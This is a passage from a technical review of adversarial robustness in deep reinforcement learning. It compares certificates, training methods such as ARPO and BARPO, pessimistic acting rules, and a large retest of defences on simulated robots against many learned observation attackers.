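With $\beta = -0.6$, an even chance of a return of 0 or 1 is worth 0.43, although its mean is 0.5.

Li and colleagues' derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, which seems to exclude most of the attacks that matter for a policy. They justify this by saying that the first perturbation affects everything afterwards, but that is not a proof. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, however, the adaptive lemma justifies the assumption. It implies that an attacker who spreads the budget over later steps cannot change the distribution of episodes more than one who uses it all on the first observation.

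Li and colleagues also trained agents with different levels of risk aversion. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the certified returns rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from -0.3 to -0.7, then fell at -0.8. A simpler task suggests a reason. In it, an agent decides when to service a machine, with planned maintenance costing 2 and a breakdown costing 5. A cautious agent services the machine earlier, so misreading the machine's wear is less likely to lead to a breakdown, but an agent that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary maintenance.

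The gains were largest for large budgets, where the certificates provide little information about attacks. The noise on Lunar Lander was 0.05, and the budgets ranged up to 1. Even a budget of 0.2 lowers the guaranteed probability of success from 95% to under 1%. At such budgets, the bound depends mostly on the worst few episodes without an attacker, so the gains may only reflect fewer crashes. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) had already proposed training agents to maximise their certified radius, although Li and colleagues describe their own work as the first attempt to improve such certificates through training.

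### How the budgets compare with those in empirical tests

The methods differ in cost and in the length of the episodes that they can handle.

| Certificate | What it bounds | Attacker's budget | Noise draws per action | Steps per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Mean return or chance of reaching a target | Total for the episode | 1 | About 100 to 999 |
| CROP, single actions | Each action | Per step | 10,000 | 30 to 500 |
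| CROP, global smoothing | Mean or percentile of the return | Per step | 1 | 30 to 500 |
| CROP, search | Lowest return from one starting state | Per step | 10,000 | 10 to 200 |

In Wu and colleagues' tests, processing 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds, which is too slow for an agent that must act in real time. The search took between a few hours and five days. It reached 200 steps on the Atari games but only 10 on Cartpole, where the agent earns a reward at every step.

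Empirical Atari tests usually allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255. Changing every pixel by that amount gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.33 for an 84 × 84 greyscale frame and 1.25 for a 210 × 160 full-colour frame. RADIAL's certified return of 1 on Freeway holds for an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, so it covers the empirical budget in either format. However, Freeway is unusually easy, and SA-DQN with convex relaxation already had certificates for all of its actions there.

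Pong is far from this level. With $\sigma = 0.03$, a radius of 0.33 would require the bracket in CROP's formula to equal 22. Even if the two best actions had average values at 99.9% and 0.1% of the range, the bracket would be only about 6. Policy smoothing has to cover the total perturbation over all frames, which is 3.3 for 100 greyscale frames. Guaranteeing even a 50% success rate for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would require $\sigma = 2$, twice the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

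The simulated robots are harder still to certify. The usual budget for Hopper is 0.075 for each of 11 sensor readings, which gives a total ℓ2 budget of 7.9 over 1,000 steps. The same 50% guarantee would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.8, or 64 times the largest change the attacker can make to a reading. CROP's search avoids the growth with episode length, but it needs a finite set of actions, and Hopper's actions are continuous.

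## What robust training costs in ordinary performance: the BARPO experiments

Many of the robust policies so far earn less than ordinary ones when nobody attacks them. One explanation is that even the best robust policy must give up some natural return, in which case a developer has to decide how much to give up. Another is that a policy with both robustness and high natural return exists but training fails to find it, in which case the developer needs a better training method.

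### When robustness should cost nothing

In the three-state example behind SA-PPO, the attacker could show the agent states that call for a different action, and no policy was best under attack from every starting state. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) considers a weaker attacker. It uses the intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP), a framework that Li's group introduced in 2024. There, the attacker may replace a state $s$ only with states from a set $B^*(s)$ that have the same best action as $s$.

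One policy is then optimal with and without an attacker. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy when nobody attacks, and let $V^{\pi\circ\nu}$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under attacker $\nu$. For every policy $\pi$ and state $s$,

$$\min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\;\le\; V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\; V^{\pi^*}(s)\;=\;\min_\nu V^{\pi^*\circ\nu}(s)$$

The first inequality holds because an attacker can always leave the observations unchanged. The final equality holds because $\pi^*$ takes the same action under any permitted false observation as it would under the true one. Under this assumption, any natural return that robust training loses is a failure of the training.

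Li and colleagues think the assumption fits most practical tasks, but it fails in a 5 × 5 grid world from *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026). Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the gold gives 10 and ends the episode, and the attacker may report any cell next to the true one. Suppose the gold is in the top row. The agent must move right from the cell to the left of the gold, and up from the cell below it. The attacker can report either of these cells as the one diagonally below and to the left of the gold, where both moves are equally good. If the policy moves up from the reported cell, an agent that is actually to the left of the gold walks into the wall. The attacker can repeat the report until the episode stops after 1,000 steps, for a return of -1,000 instead of 10. If the policy moves right,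 the attacker can trap an agent that starts below the gold.

The assumption is also doubtful for simulated robots. The best force on a joint probably varies smoothly with the joint's angle, so almost any change to the readings would change the best action a little. The robot experiments use the usual fixed budgets without a check that the best action stays the same. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to them, and only experiments can show how much return a robot must lose to become robust.

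### Training against the strongest attack

Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that learns only from attacked observations, which they call adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO). The agent collects its experience without an attacker, which avoids the main problem of naive adversarial training. For each state in the batch, a gradient search then finds the permitted observation that most lowers PPO's training objective, by making good actions less likely and bad ones more likely. PPO updates the policy as if the agent had acted on that observation.

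In the theory, the strongest attacker minimises the return over the whole episode. The search in the experiments only approximates this attacker, because it treats each state separately and scores actions using experience collected without attacks.

The BARPO experiments trained 17 agents with each method and tested the median agent under six attacks, including the learned SA-RL and PA-AD attackers. Compared with ordinary PPO, ARPO lowered natural return by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d (the paper reports 56%), 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. It also raised the lowest return under attack on every robot. On Ant, natural return fell from 5,381 to 1,709, while the lowest return under attack rose from -3,107 to 1,648.

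ARPO's Hopper result suggests that it had trained poorly. The agent earned a return of 2,101 without an attack but 3,156 under the critic-based attack, so it did better with false observations than with true ones.

### How an attacker can create a trap

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a strong attacker makes training more likely to get stuck. They proved that ARPO approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but that point may not be the best policy. The proof relies on smoothness assumptions, which they acknowledge may not hold for deep networks. Ordinary policy training has the same limitation, but they argue that the attacker adds more stationary points, many with low returns.

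They illustrate this with an ISA-MDP that has two states and two actions. The attacker may swap the states, but this doesn't hurt the best policy, because action 1 is best in both. A policy consists of two numbers, the probability $p$ of taking action 1 in state 1 and the probability $q$ of taking it in state 2. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1.03, averaged over the two starting states, and always taking action 2 has a value of -0.65. In state 1, action 1 is the better choice only if $q$ is above about 0.78.

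Suppose training starts from a policy that always takes action 2. Without an attacker, raising $q$ improves the value immediately. Once $q$ passes 0.78, raising $p$ improves it too, and training reaches the best policy. With an attacker, raising $q$ alone lowers the value, because the attacker swaps the observations and the agent takes action 1 in state 1, where it does harm, instead of in state 2, where it would help. Raising $p$ and $q$ together gives the attacker nothing to exploit, but the value falls from -0.65 to about -0.94 before it rises to 1.03. A method that only takes steps that improve the value therefore stays at -0.65.

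About a third of the starting policies ended in this trap. From the same starting point, ordinary training finds a policy that is both optimal and fully robust, so training against the attacker only hinders learning here.

### BARPO trains on the largest change of action

The remedy, bilevel ARPO or BARPO, gives the attacker a different goal. The outer level still looks for the policy with the highest return under attack. At the inner level, the attacker tries to change the action probabilities as much as possible, whether or not the change does harm:

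$$\max_\theta V^{\pi_\theta\circ\nu}\quad\text{where}\quad \nu(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

Suppose an attacker can turn a car's steering by 3 degrees towards an empty lane or by 2 degrees towards a wall. ARPO would train on the turn towards the wall, while BARPO would train on the larger turn towards the empty lane. Many large changes are harmless, so the return is higher under BARPO's attack than under ARPO's, and the dips that block training should be shallower.

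SA-PPO searches for the same observation but penalises the resulting change in action. BARPO instead trains the policy to choose good actions when it receives the altered observation. The full version also trains on true observations by adding BARPO's loss, weighted by $\kappa$, to the ordinary PPO loss.

Li and colleagues support the new goal with a bound on the damage done by an attacker who takes $K$ small gradient steps to lower the value:

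$$V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta}{\lambda_{\max}(F)\,K}\,D_{KL}+\text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $\delta$ depends on the step size, and $\lambda_{\max}(F)$ measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to the observation. The bound implies that a value-lowering attack that changes the actions a lot must also do some damage. It does not cover BARPO's own attack, which does not depend on value and may do no harm, so the support for BARPO comes from its experimental results.

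### Results and rivals

The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return under the six attacks. "With PPO loss" means that training also used true observations. Li and colleagues retrained the rival methods themselves.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / -213 | 5,381 / -3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
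| ARPO with PPO loss | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO alone | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| BARPO with PPO loss | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
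| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

BARPO alone had a higher natural return than ARPO on every robot. Its lowest return under attack was also higher, although only by 4% on Hopper. Robustness therefore did not require ARPO's losses in natural return, and ARPO had failed at its own goal of maximising the return under attack. The lack of true observations in training cannot explain the losses either, since BARPO alone also trained without them.

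The difference was largest on Humanoid, where the tests used only the four attacks that need no trained attacker. ARPO's return without an attack was 551, compared with 5,227 for PPO, and it did worse than PPO even under attack (522 against 910). BARPO's return was 6,177 without an attack and at least 5,871 under attack.

These results are consistent with the idea that training gets stuck in traps, but they don't prove it. The detailed maps of where training gets stuck come from the two-state example, and a milder attack could help a robot learn for other reasons. Adding the PPO loss to ARPO also restored ARPO's natural return, but its lowest return under attack stayed below 1,200 on HalfCheetah and Ant.

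Among the published methods, BARPO with the PPO loss had the highest minimum return on all four robots, but SA-PPO had higher natural returns on Walker2d and Ant. On Ant, SA-PPO also did better under five of the six attacks, including SA-RL (4,227 against BARPO's 3,367), and did worse only under PA-AD. On Hopper, WocaR did better than BARPO under PA-AD, and SA-PPO did better under Robust Sarsa. The retrained WocaR agents' minimum returns were 39 to 58% of those in WocaR's original tests, so BARPO's lead may depend on how well the other methods were trained. BARPO took about twice as long to train as ordinary PPO, much like the other robust methods.

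Every robot had at least one setting of the weight $\kappa$ that beat PPO on both natural return and lowest return, but on Ant and HalfCheetah, further robustness came with a lower natural return. On Ant, a weight of 0.1 gave a natural return of 5,596 and a lowest return of 439, both better than PPO's. Raising the weight to 1 reduced the natural return to 5,024 and increased the lowest return to 2,825. On HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.3 to 1 reduced the natural return by 994 and increased the lowest return by only 255.

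### Comparison with image classifiers

Adversarially trained image classifiers lose roughly six to eight points of clean accuracy compared with similar undefended ones. ARPO's drops in natural return were far larger. BARPO trained with the PPO loss had a natural return 4% lower than PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant, but 20% higher on Hopper, 1.5% higher on Walker2d and 27% higher on Humanoid. SA-PPO also raised natural return on Humanoid in its original tests. Points of accuracy and percentages of return are different units, so they can be compared only broadly.

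Robust training has more room to improve ordinary performance in robot control than in image classification. The best undefended classifiers already get nearly every clean CIFAR-10 image right, but PPO often stops well short of the best possible policy. The standard deviation of Hopper's natural return over 50 episodes was 638 with PPO and 20 with BARPO, which suggests that the PPO agent sometimes fell even when nobody attacked it. Training on altered observations may have made the BARPO agent's gait steadier.

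Robust training can still noticeably reduce ordinary performance when the starting algorithm is stronger. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, ordinary SAC's return was about twice what PPO usually gets, and the robust versions of SAC lost 42 to 46% of it, perhaps because the fastest gait depends on precise readings. On the other three robots, the robust versions lost at most 5%. BARPO may therefore keep PPO's natural return partly because that return is below what is achievable.

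### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Another way to protect natural return is to limit how much damage the training attack may do. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues aim to do this by preserving a set fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the normal and worst-case returns achievable in every state. If those returns are 10 and 2 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the attack must leave a return of at least $2 + 0.3 \times 8 = 4.4$ achievable.

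If the strongest attack would eliminate all reward everywhere, the policy that is best without an attack is also best under the limited attack. Every route loses the same share of its value, so the agent has no reason to take a safer one. This matches the ISA-MDP result, except that the condition here concerns the remaining reward rather than the best action.

When some routes are safer than others, $\alpha$ sets how much ordinary return the agent should give up for safety. Ignoring a correction term, the agent should switch to a safer action if the gain in worst-case value exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in ordinary value. To justify losing 1 unit of ordinary value, the worst-case gain must exceed 0.43 when $\alpha = 0.3$ and 2.33 when $\alpha = 0.7$.

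For neural-network policies, a learned critic estimates the return at each attack strength and sets the strength accordingly. If its estimates are wrong, the task may still become unsolvable. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of $\alpha$ preserved natural performance and made policies robust to a wide range of attack strengths. These policies did better than ones trained with a fixed or random strength.

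### Caution in learning and caution in acting

Natural return can also suffer because an agent acts too cautiously after training. In 2024, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng proposed a method in which the agent keeps a list of the states it could be in, given its past observations and actions. It then takes the action with the best worst-case value over that list. The agent also learns its action values with the same worst-case reasoning.

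Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether an agent could be cautious only during training. Their variant, PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target), uses the worst-case rule to choose actions while it collects experience under attack. It learns its values by ordinary Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action at the next step. After training, it takes the action with the highest value for what it observes.

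They trained 500 agents of each kind on the 5 × 5 grid and also tested each set of learned values with the other rule for acting. The last column shows the average of each agent's lowest return across runs against 21 learned attackers and a run without an attack.

| Learned values | Rule for acting | No attack, mean | No attack, median | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest value | 7.35 | 7.38 | -969 |
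| PB-GT | Highest value | 7.45 | 7.44 | -950 |
| PB-GT | Worst case | -732 | -828 | -848 |
| Pessimistic | Highest value | -15 | 7.09 | -976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst case | -687 | -788 | -744 |

PB-GT kept its natural return but was hardly more robust than ordinary Q-learning. Using the worst-case rule after training provided most of the protection and caused most of the loss in natural return. Even without an attacker, the agent's list held between three and four cells on average, and neighbouring cells on this grid often need different moves. About 70% of the fully pessimistic agents' episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Of the 500 agents, 268 had a lower return without an attack than under any attacker.

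The worst-case rule reduces ordinary performance much less when the attacker's budget is small relative to the environment. On a continuous version of the grid, the attacker could shift the reported position by half a step in each direction. The fully pessimistic agents earned 3.67 without an attack, compared with 4.08 for ordinary agents. Under attackers trained against each agent, the pessimistic agents earned 1.34, while the ordinary agents fell to -18.12.

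In CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues applied the worst-case rule to ordinary networks without retraining them. With this rule, the agents kept the full score of 500 when there was no attack, under random noise, and under a search for harmful observations. With the usual rule, the same networks fell to about 300 under both attacks. In a smaller test that attacked only the pole's sensors, raising the attack budget from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the worst score to about 140. The worst-case rule also made each decision about 34 times slower and needed an exact model of the physics to update the list of possible states.

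### Choosing a policy after meeting the attacker

An agent that keeps several policies does not have to settle on one level of caution before deployment. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, train a small set of policies and choose among them according to the rewards they earn in use. The goal is low regret, the difference between the total return of the best single policy in hindsight and what the agent earned over $T$ episodes:

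$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu^t)-J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, and $\pi^t$ and $\nu^t$ are the agent's policy and the attacker in episode $t$. Low regret requires a high natural return if the attacker rarely appears, and robustness if the attacker is always present.

Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret against every possible policy, even if the attacker has only two options in each state. They therefore compare the agent only with the policies in its own set. Training adds policies that are not "dominated". A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose one policy earns 100 without an attack and 10 under a strong attack, and another earns 70 and 60. Choosing between them with equal probability earns 85 and 35 on average, so a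 third policy that earns 80 and 30 adds nothing.

In use, the agent draws one policy at random for each episode and gives more weight to those that have earned more. With $n$ policies and episodes of $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{T}}+\text{gap}$$

The gap is the most that a policy outside the set could gain over the best policy inside it, against any single attacker. A larger set can reduce the gap but takes longer to learn from, and some problems need a large set. With five policies, the bound doesn't guarantee that the first term has fallen to 10% of the maximum return until about 3,200 episodes, though learning may be much faster in practice.

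Liu and colleagues report better returns than earlier methods on simulated robots, both with and without attacks, including against attackers that change over time. However, the agent has to observe its true rewards after deployment, and the guarantee covers only the average over many episodes. An attacker could wait to attack until the agent favours its least cautious policy, then do serious damage in a single episode.

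## Retesting six defences against 2,328 attackers each

Later studies that retrained WocaR measured much lower worst-case returns than its original tests had. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues tested WocaR, four other published defences and their own new method, Advis, using more than ten times as many attackers per agent as the earlier studies they list.

The other four defences were SA-PPO's smoothness regulariser, RADIAL, ATLA and PA-ATLA. All six methods used PPO to train policies for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with 2 million steps and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Andam and colleagues then trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers against each agent. The attackers covered 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds each. Every attacker played 1,000 episodes. Testing the six methods took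 about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or 1,382 per agent, whereas training an agent took less than five hours.

### Attacks tuned on one defence rarely suit another

To test whether a few well-chosen attackers would be enough, Andam and colleagues ranked 432 combinations of PA-AD settings by the damage they did to each defence. They kept the strongest 5% for each defence, about 22 combinations, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share four entries score 4/40, or 0.1. The scores were low for the six defences, so the strongest settings against one defence were seldom among the strongest against another. A tester who reuses the settings from an earlier paper could therefore conclude that an agent is robust when the attack was just badly tuned.

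The comparison does not control for the random seed used in training the attackers. A combination that does well with one seed may do badly with another. Comparing lists from different seeds against the same defence would show how much of the mismatch is due to the defences.

A smaller random search did not fully replace a large grid of settings. Andam and colleagues trained Robust Sarsa attackers against PA-ATLA using 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly drawn combinations of settings. None found a stronger attack than the full grid of 144 combinations, though the larger searches came closer.

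### Why the average attacker is misleading

Suppose one agent earns 4,000 against 95 attackers and nothing against five others, while a second agent earns 3,500 against all 100. The first has the higher mean (3,800) and median, but a real attacker would use one of the five attacks that work. Andam and colleagues found the same pattern among five agents facing 432 PA-AD attackers. The mean and median were both higher for an agent that some attackers could ruin than for one that none could.

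They therefore report the minimum return and the conditional value at risk, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, which is the average return against the worst share $\alpha$ of attackers. In the example, $\text{CVaR}_{0.05}$ is 0 for the first agent and 3,500 for the second. With 2,328 attackers, $\text{CVaR}_{0.01}$ is the average return against the worst 23.

Rare failures are also easy to miss in a small test. If 1% of attackers can break an agent, a random sample of 50 attackers will include none of them about 60% of the time.

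CVaR has its own weakness, because it depends on which attackers the tester includes. Adding a thousand useless attackers would raise it without making the agent any safer, but would leave the minimum unchanged. Both measures can also miss failures, because Andam and colleagues score each attacker by the interquartile mean of the episode returns, which drops the best and worst quarters. A robot that fell in one episode out of five could therefore score as if it never fell.

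### Returns under the strongest attack

The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness regulariser | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
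| WocaR | 5,666 / -89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Under attack on HalfCheetah, the smoothness regulariser kept 77% of its natural return and RADIAL kept 99%, while WocaR and ATLA lost nearly all of theirs. On the other two robots, Hopper and Walker2d, none of the five older defences kept as much as a third of its natural return. On both HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR had the highest natural return and the lowest return under attack.

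Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots, but its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah was only 2%, and its natural return on Hopper was the lowest of the six. On Walker2d, the ranking depends on how much weight the tester gives the strongest attackers. Advis had a higher CVaR than the smoothness regulariser up to $\alpha = 0.02$, but a lower one beyond that. Only a small share of the attackers could severely reduce the regularised agent's return, a weakness that a small test misses.

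The tests did not include an undefended agent, so they don't show whether ATLA and WocaR gave any protection on Walker2d. The returns also aren't directly comparable with those in older studies, because Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator.

Robust Sarsa took the least computing time and was the strongest attack in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and robot. SA-RL was strongest in seven. PA-AD was strongest in only one, although it used about two-thirds of the computing time and had been much stronger than SA-RL against most robots in its original tests. An error in the appendix may help explain this result. The formula there for the new PA-AD attack leaves out the action chosen by the director, so an attack that followed it would just make the largest possible change of action. The main text gives the correct formula, so the omission could be a misprint.

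Even this many attackers may have missed the worst case, because the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers all trained with PPO. Nakanishi and colleagues had found that attackers trained with SAC can do far more damage.

### How Advis estimates returns under attack

ATLA trains an attacker, and WocaR trains an extra critic. Advis, short for adversarial importance sampling, needs neither, because it estimates the return under attack from episodes the agent has already played without an attack.

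Importance sampling uses episodes from one policy to estimate how another would perform. Suppose an agent takes a good action, worth 10, in half of its episodes and a bad one, worth 0, in the rest. If an attack lowers the good action's probability to 0.3, the good episodes get a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the bad ones 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The weighted average return is 3, which is the agent's expected return under attack.

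For an episode with many actions, the weights multiply:

$$\rho=\prod_{k}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)},\qquad \hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i R_i$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that played the $N$ episodes, $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ gives the probability of each action under attack. Advis takes $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ from RADIAL's worst-case bounds on the action probabilities. RADIAL scores each step separately, whereas the product in Advis accounts for attacks on several steps in a row.

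The product is also the main difficulty. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 50 steps, the weight is 0.005, and if it is 1.1, the weight is 117. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. Advis limits this by calculating weights over short stretches of an episode, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, and raising the attack budget gradually during training. Short stretches make the estimate steadier, but it covers fewer future steps.

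Andam and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased or consistent, but that is true only if some attacker could cause the policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which may not be possible. Advis, like RADIAL, assumes that every good action has its lowest probability at once, and the assumed probabilities need not add up to one. An attacker who shifts a car's steering to the left makes right-hand turns less likely and left-hand turns more likely, so if there are good actions on both sides, no single false observation makes all of them less likely. The estimate is therefore better understood as a training signal than as a measurement of the worst case.

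Advis adds one of three penalties to the PPO loss. The first penalises a low estimated return under attack, the second penalises any gap between the normal and attacked returns, and the third penalises that gap only when the attacked return is lower. No penalty was best on every robot. With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.67 hours to train, compared with 2.19 for the smoothness regulariser and 4.57 for PA-ATLA.

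Further tests used only the Robust Sarsa attack and compared Advis with RADIAL and the smoothness regulariser. Advis earned the highest return at every attack budget, though sometimes only narrowly. On Hopper at a budget of 0.1, it had a return of 1,116, compared with 1,079 for the regulariser. On Walker2d, doubling the budget to 0.1 cut Advis's return from 3,190 to 910. When all three methods used A3C instead of PPO, Advis led clearly on Walker2d but by only 4 points on Hopper.

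### What the retest left out of the older defences

Andam and colleagues wanted to isolate what each method contributes, so they did not add the smoothness regulariser to the other methods. This removed part of WocaR, which as published combines the worst-case critic with a weighted version of the regulariser. They also tested ATLA without either the regulariser or the LSTM that its strongest version had used. The low returns for WocaR and ATLA therefore do not show that the published methods fail.

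The fairest comparison for the retested ATLA agent is with the feedforward version from the original tests, because neither used a regulariser. On HalfCheetah, the two agents had almost the same natural return, but the lowest return was 2,170 in the original tests and 343 in the retest. Stronger attackers may explain much of this difference, though the training also changed. On Hopper, for example, ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps originally and 2 million in the retest.

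The older results have problems too. While rewriting the defences for a new software library, advrl, Andam and colleagues found that several published programs did not match their papers. WocaR's code estimated the possible actions using a fixed budget of 0.01 on every robot, although the attacks in the tests used 0.05 to 0.15. It also left out the weighting that should protect critical states. RADIAL's code used a different loss from the one in its paper. Early in training, an error in SA-PPO's code almost eliminated the noise that the Langevin search needs to get started, and later programs copied the error.

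In the December 2025 BARPO experiments, Li and colleagues used WocaR's official code, including its regulariser. WocaR's lowest return on HalfCheetah (2,270) was well above those of the smoothness regulariser and RADIAL. The 2026 retest reversed this order. The two studies used different attackers, code and versions of WocaR, so neither ranking establishes which method is better.

The first-place ranking also warrants caution because Andam and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by its results against the full set of attackers. Tuning and testing on the same attacks overstates every method's robustness, especially when there are more settings to choose from. The search covered at most 72 combinations each for the smoothness regulariser and RADIAL, but 135 for Advis, not counting its alternative penalties and estimators.

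### Putting the regulariser back

In a companion paper, Andam and colleagues restored the smoothness regulariser to WocaR and RADIAL and ran the same 2,328 attackers against each. They also tested three new methods, called RaC (robustness as a constraint). As before, the table gives natural and lowest returns.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR with regulariser | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
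| RADIAL with regulariser | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the regulariser to WocaR raised its lowest return on HalfCheetah from -89 to 4,397. On Walker2d, the lowest return was 185 with WocaR alone, 401 with the regulariser alone and 4,444 with both. Both combinations beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so Advis led on those robots only when the older methods were tested separately. On Hopper, Advis still beat every method in the companion paper, and the combinations did about as well as the regulariser alone.

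Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for combining the methods. For WocaR, it adds nothing to what the regulariser's own bound already implies. Let $G$ be the gap between a policy's normal and worst-case returns, $D$ the average change an attacker can make to its action probabilities, and $C_R$ the constant in the corrected SA-PPO bound, so that $G \le C_R D$. The new bound is

$$G\;\le\;-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_{\text{wc}}\big]+2C_R D$$

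where $A_{\text{wc}}$ is the advantage of an action when attacks continue afterwards. A standard identity, which the paper itself uses in a later proof, shows that the first term on the right is exactly $-G$. The new bound therefore says that $G \le -G + 2C_R D$, which rearranges to the old one. The case for combining WocaR with the regulariser rests on the returns in the table.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

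The weight on a robustness penalty normally stays fixed during training, apart from any change in the attack budget. The RaC methods adjust it as the policy learns. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial set a tolerance $\Delta$ for the return lost under attack, for instance 20% of the natural return. After each batch of experience, they update the weight $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\nu\,(C-\Delta)\}$$

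where $C$ is the estimated loss and $\nu$ the step size. The weight rises while the estimated loss is above the tolerance and falls once it is below. RaC-SA estimates the loss from the SA-PPO bound, and RaC-Radial from the bound that combines RADIAL's term with the regulariser. RaC-Mono instead requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next.

The best results in the companion paper came from RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on the other two robots. But RaC-Radial lost 43% of its natural return on Hopper with a tolerance of 20%, so the tolerance is not a guarantee. The estimate of $C$ leaves out part of the theoretical bound and uses only the largest advantages seen in training. The weight also has an upper limit, so it may stop rising before the policy meets the constraint.

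A stricter tolerance did not always give a more robust policy. Lowering it from 20% to 10% cut RaC-Radial's return under the Robust Sarsa attack on HalfCheetah from 4,680 to 888. The tolerance is therefore an extra setting to tune, as is the weight's upper limit.

### Filtering observations before they reach the policy

A defence can also leave the policy unchanged and try to repair its observations. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) put two recurrent networks, a detector and a denoiser, in front of a trained policy. The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If its output differs from the latest observation by more than a threshold in any coordinate, the denoiser replaces that observation with an estimate of the true one.

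To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal episodes and then computed attacks on the recorded observations. The robot never had to act under attack, so it avoided the falls that ruined naive adversarial training. This approach would also be safer for a real robot.

The defended agents kept at least 91% of their natural return on five simulated robots. Under four attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, their lowest return was higher than ATLA's in five of ten comparisons. Four of those five wins came from policies trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG. With PPO, which ATLA also uses, the defence won only on Hopper.

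Xiong and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about both networks. The return fell by at most 28%, and in 23 of 40 cases it rose, once by 63%. An attacker who knows about a defence can always use the original attack instead, so a rise in return means the adaptive attack was poor. They point out that the two networks behave randomly and that the attacker has to fool the detector and the policy at once. Attackers usually handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws, but the description of this attack does not include that step.

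The attack also seems to optimise the wrong objective. To escape detection, the attacker must keep the detector's output close to the false observation. The formulas in the appendix instead push the output away from the true observation, which may not help prevent an alarm and could even trigger one. These results do not show how well the defence would resist a competent adaptive attacker.

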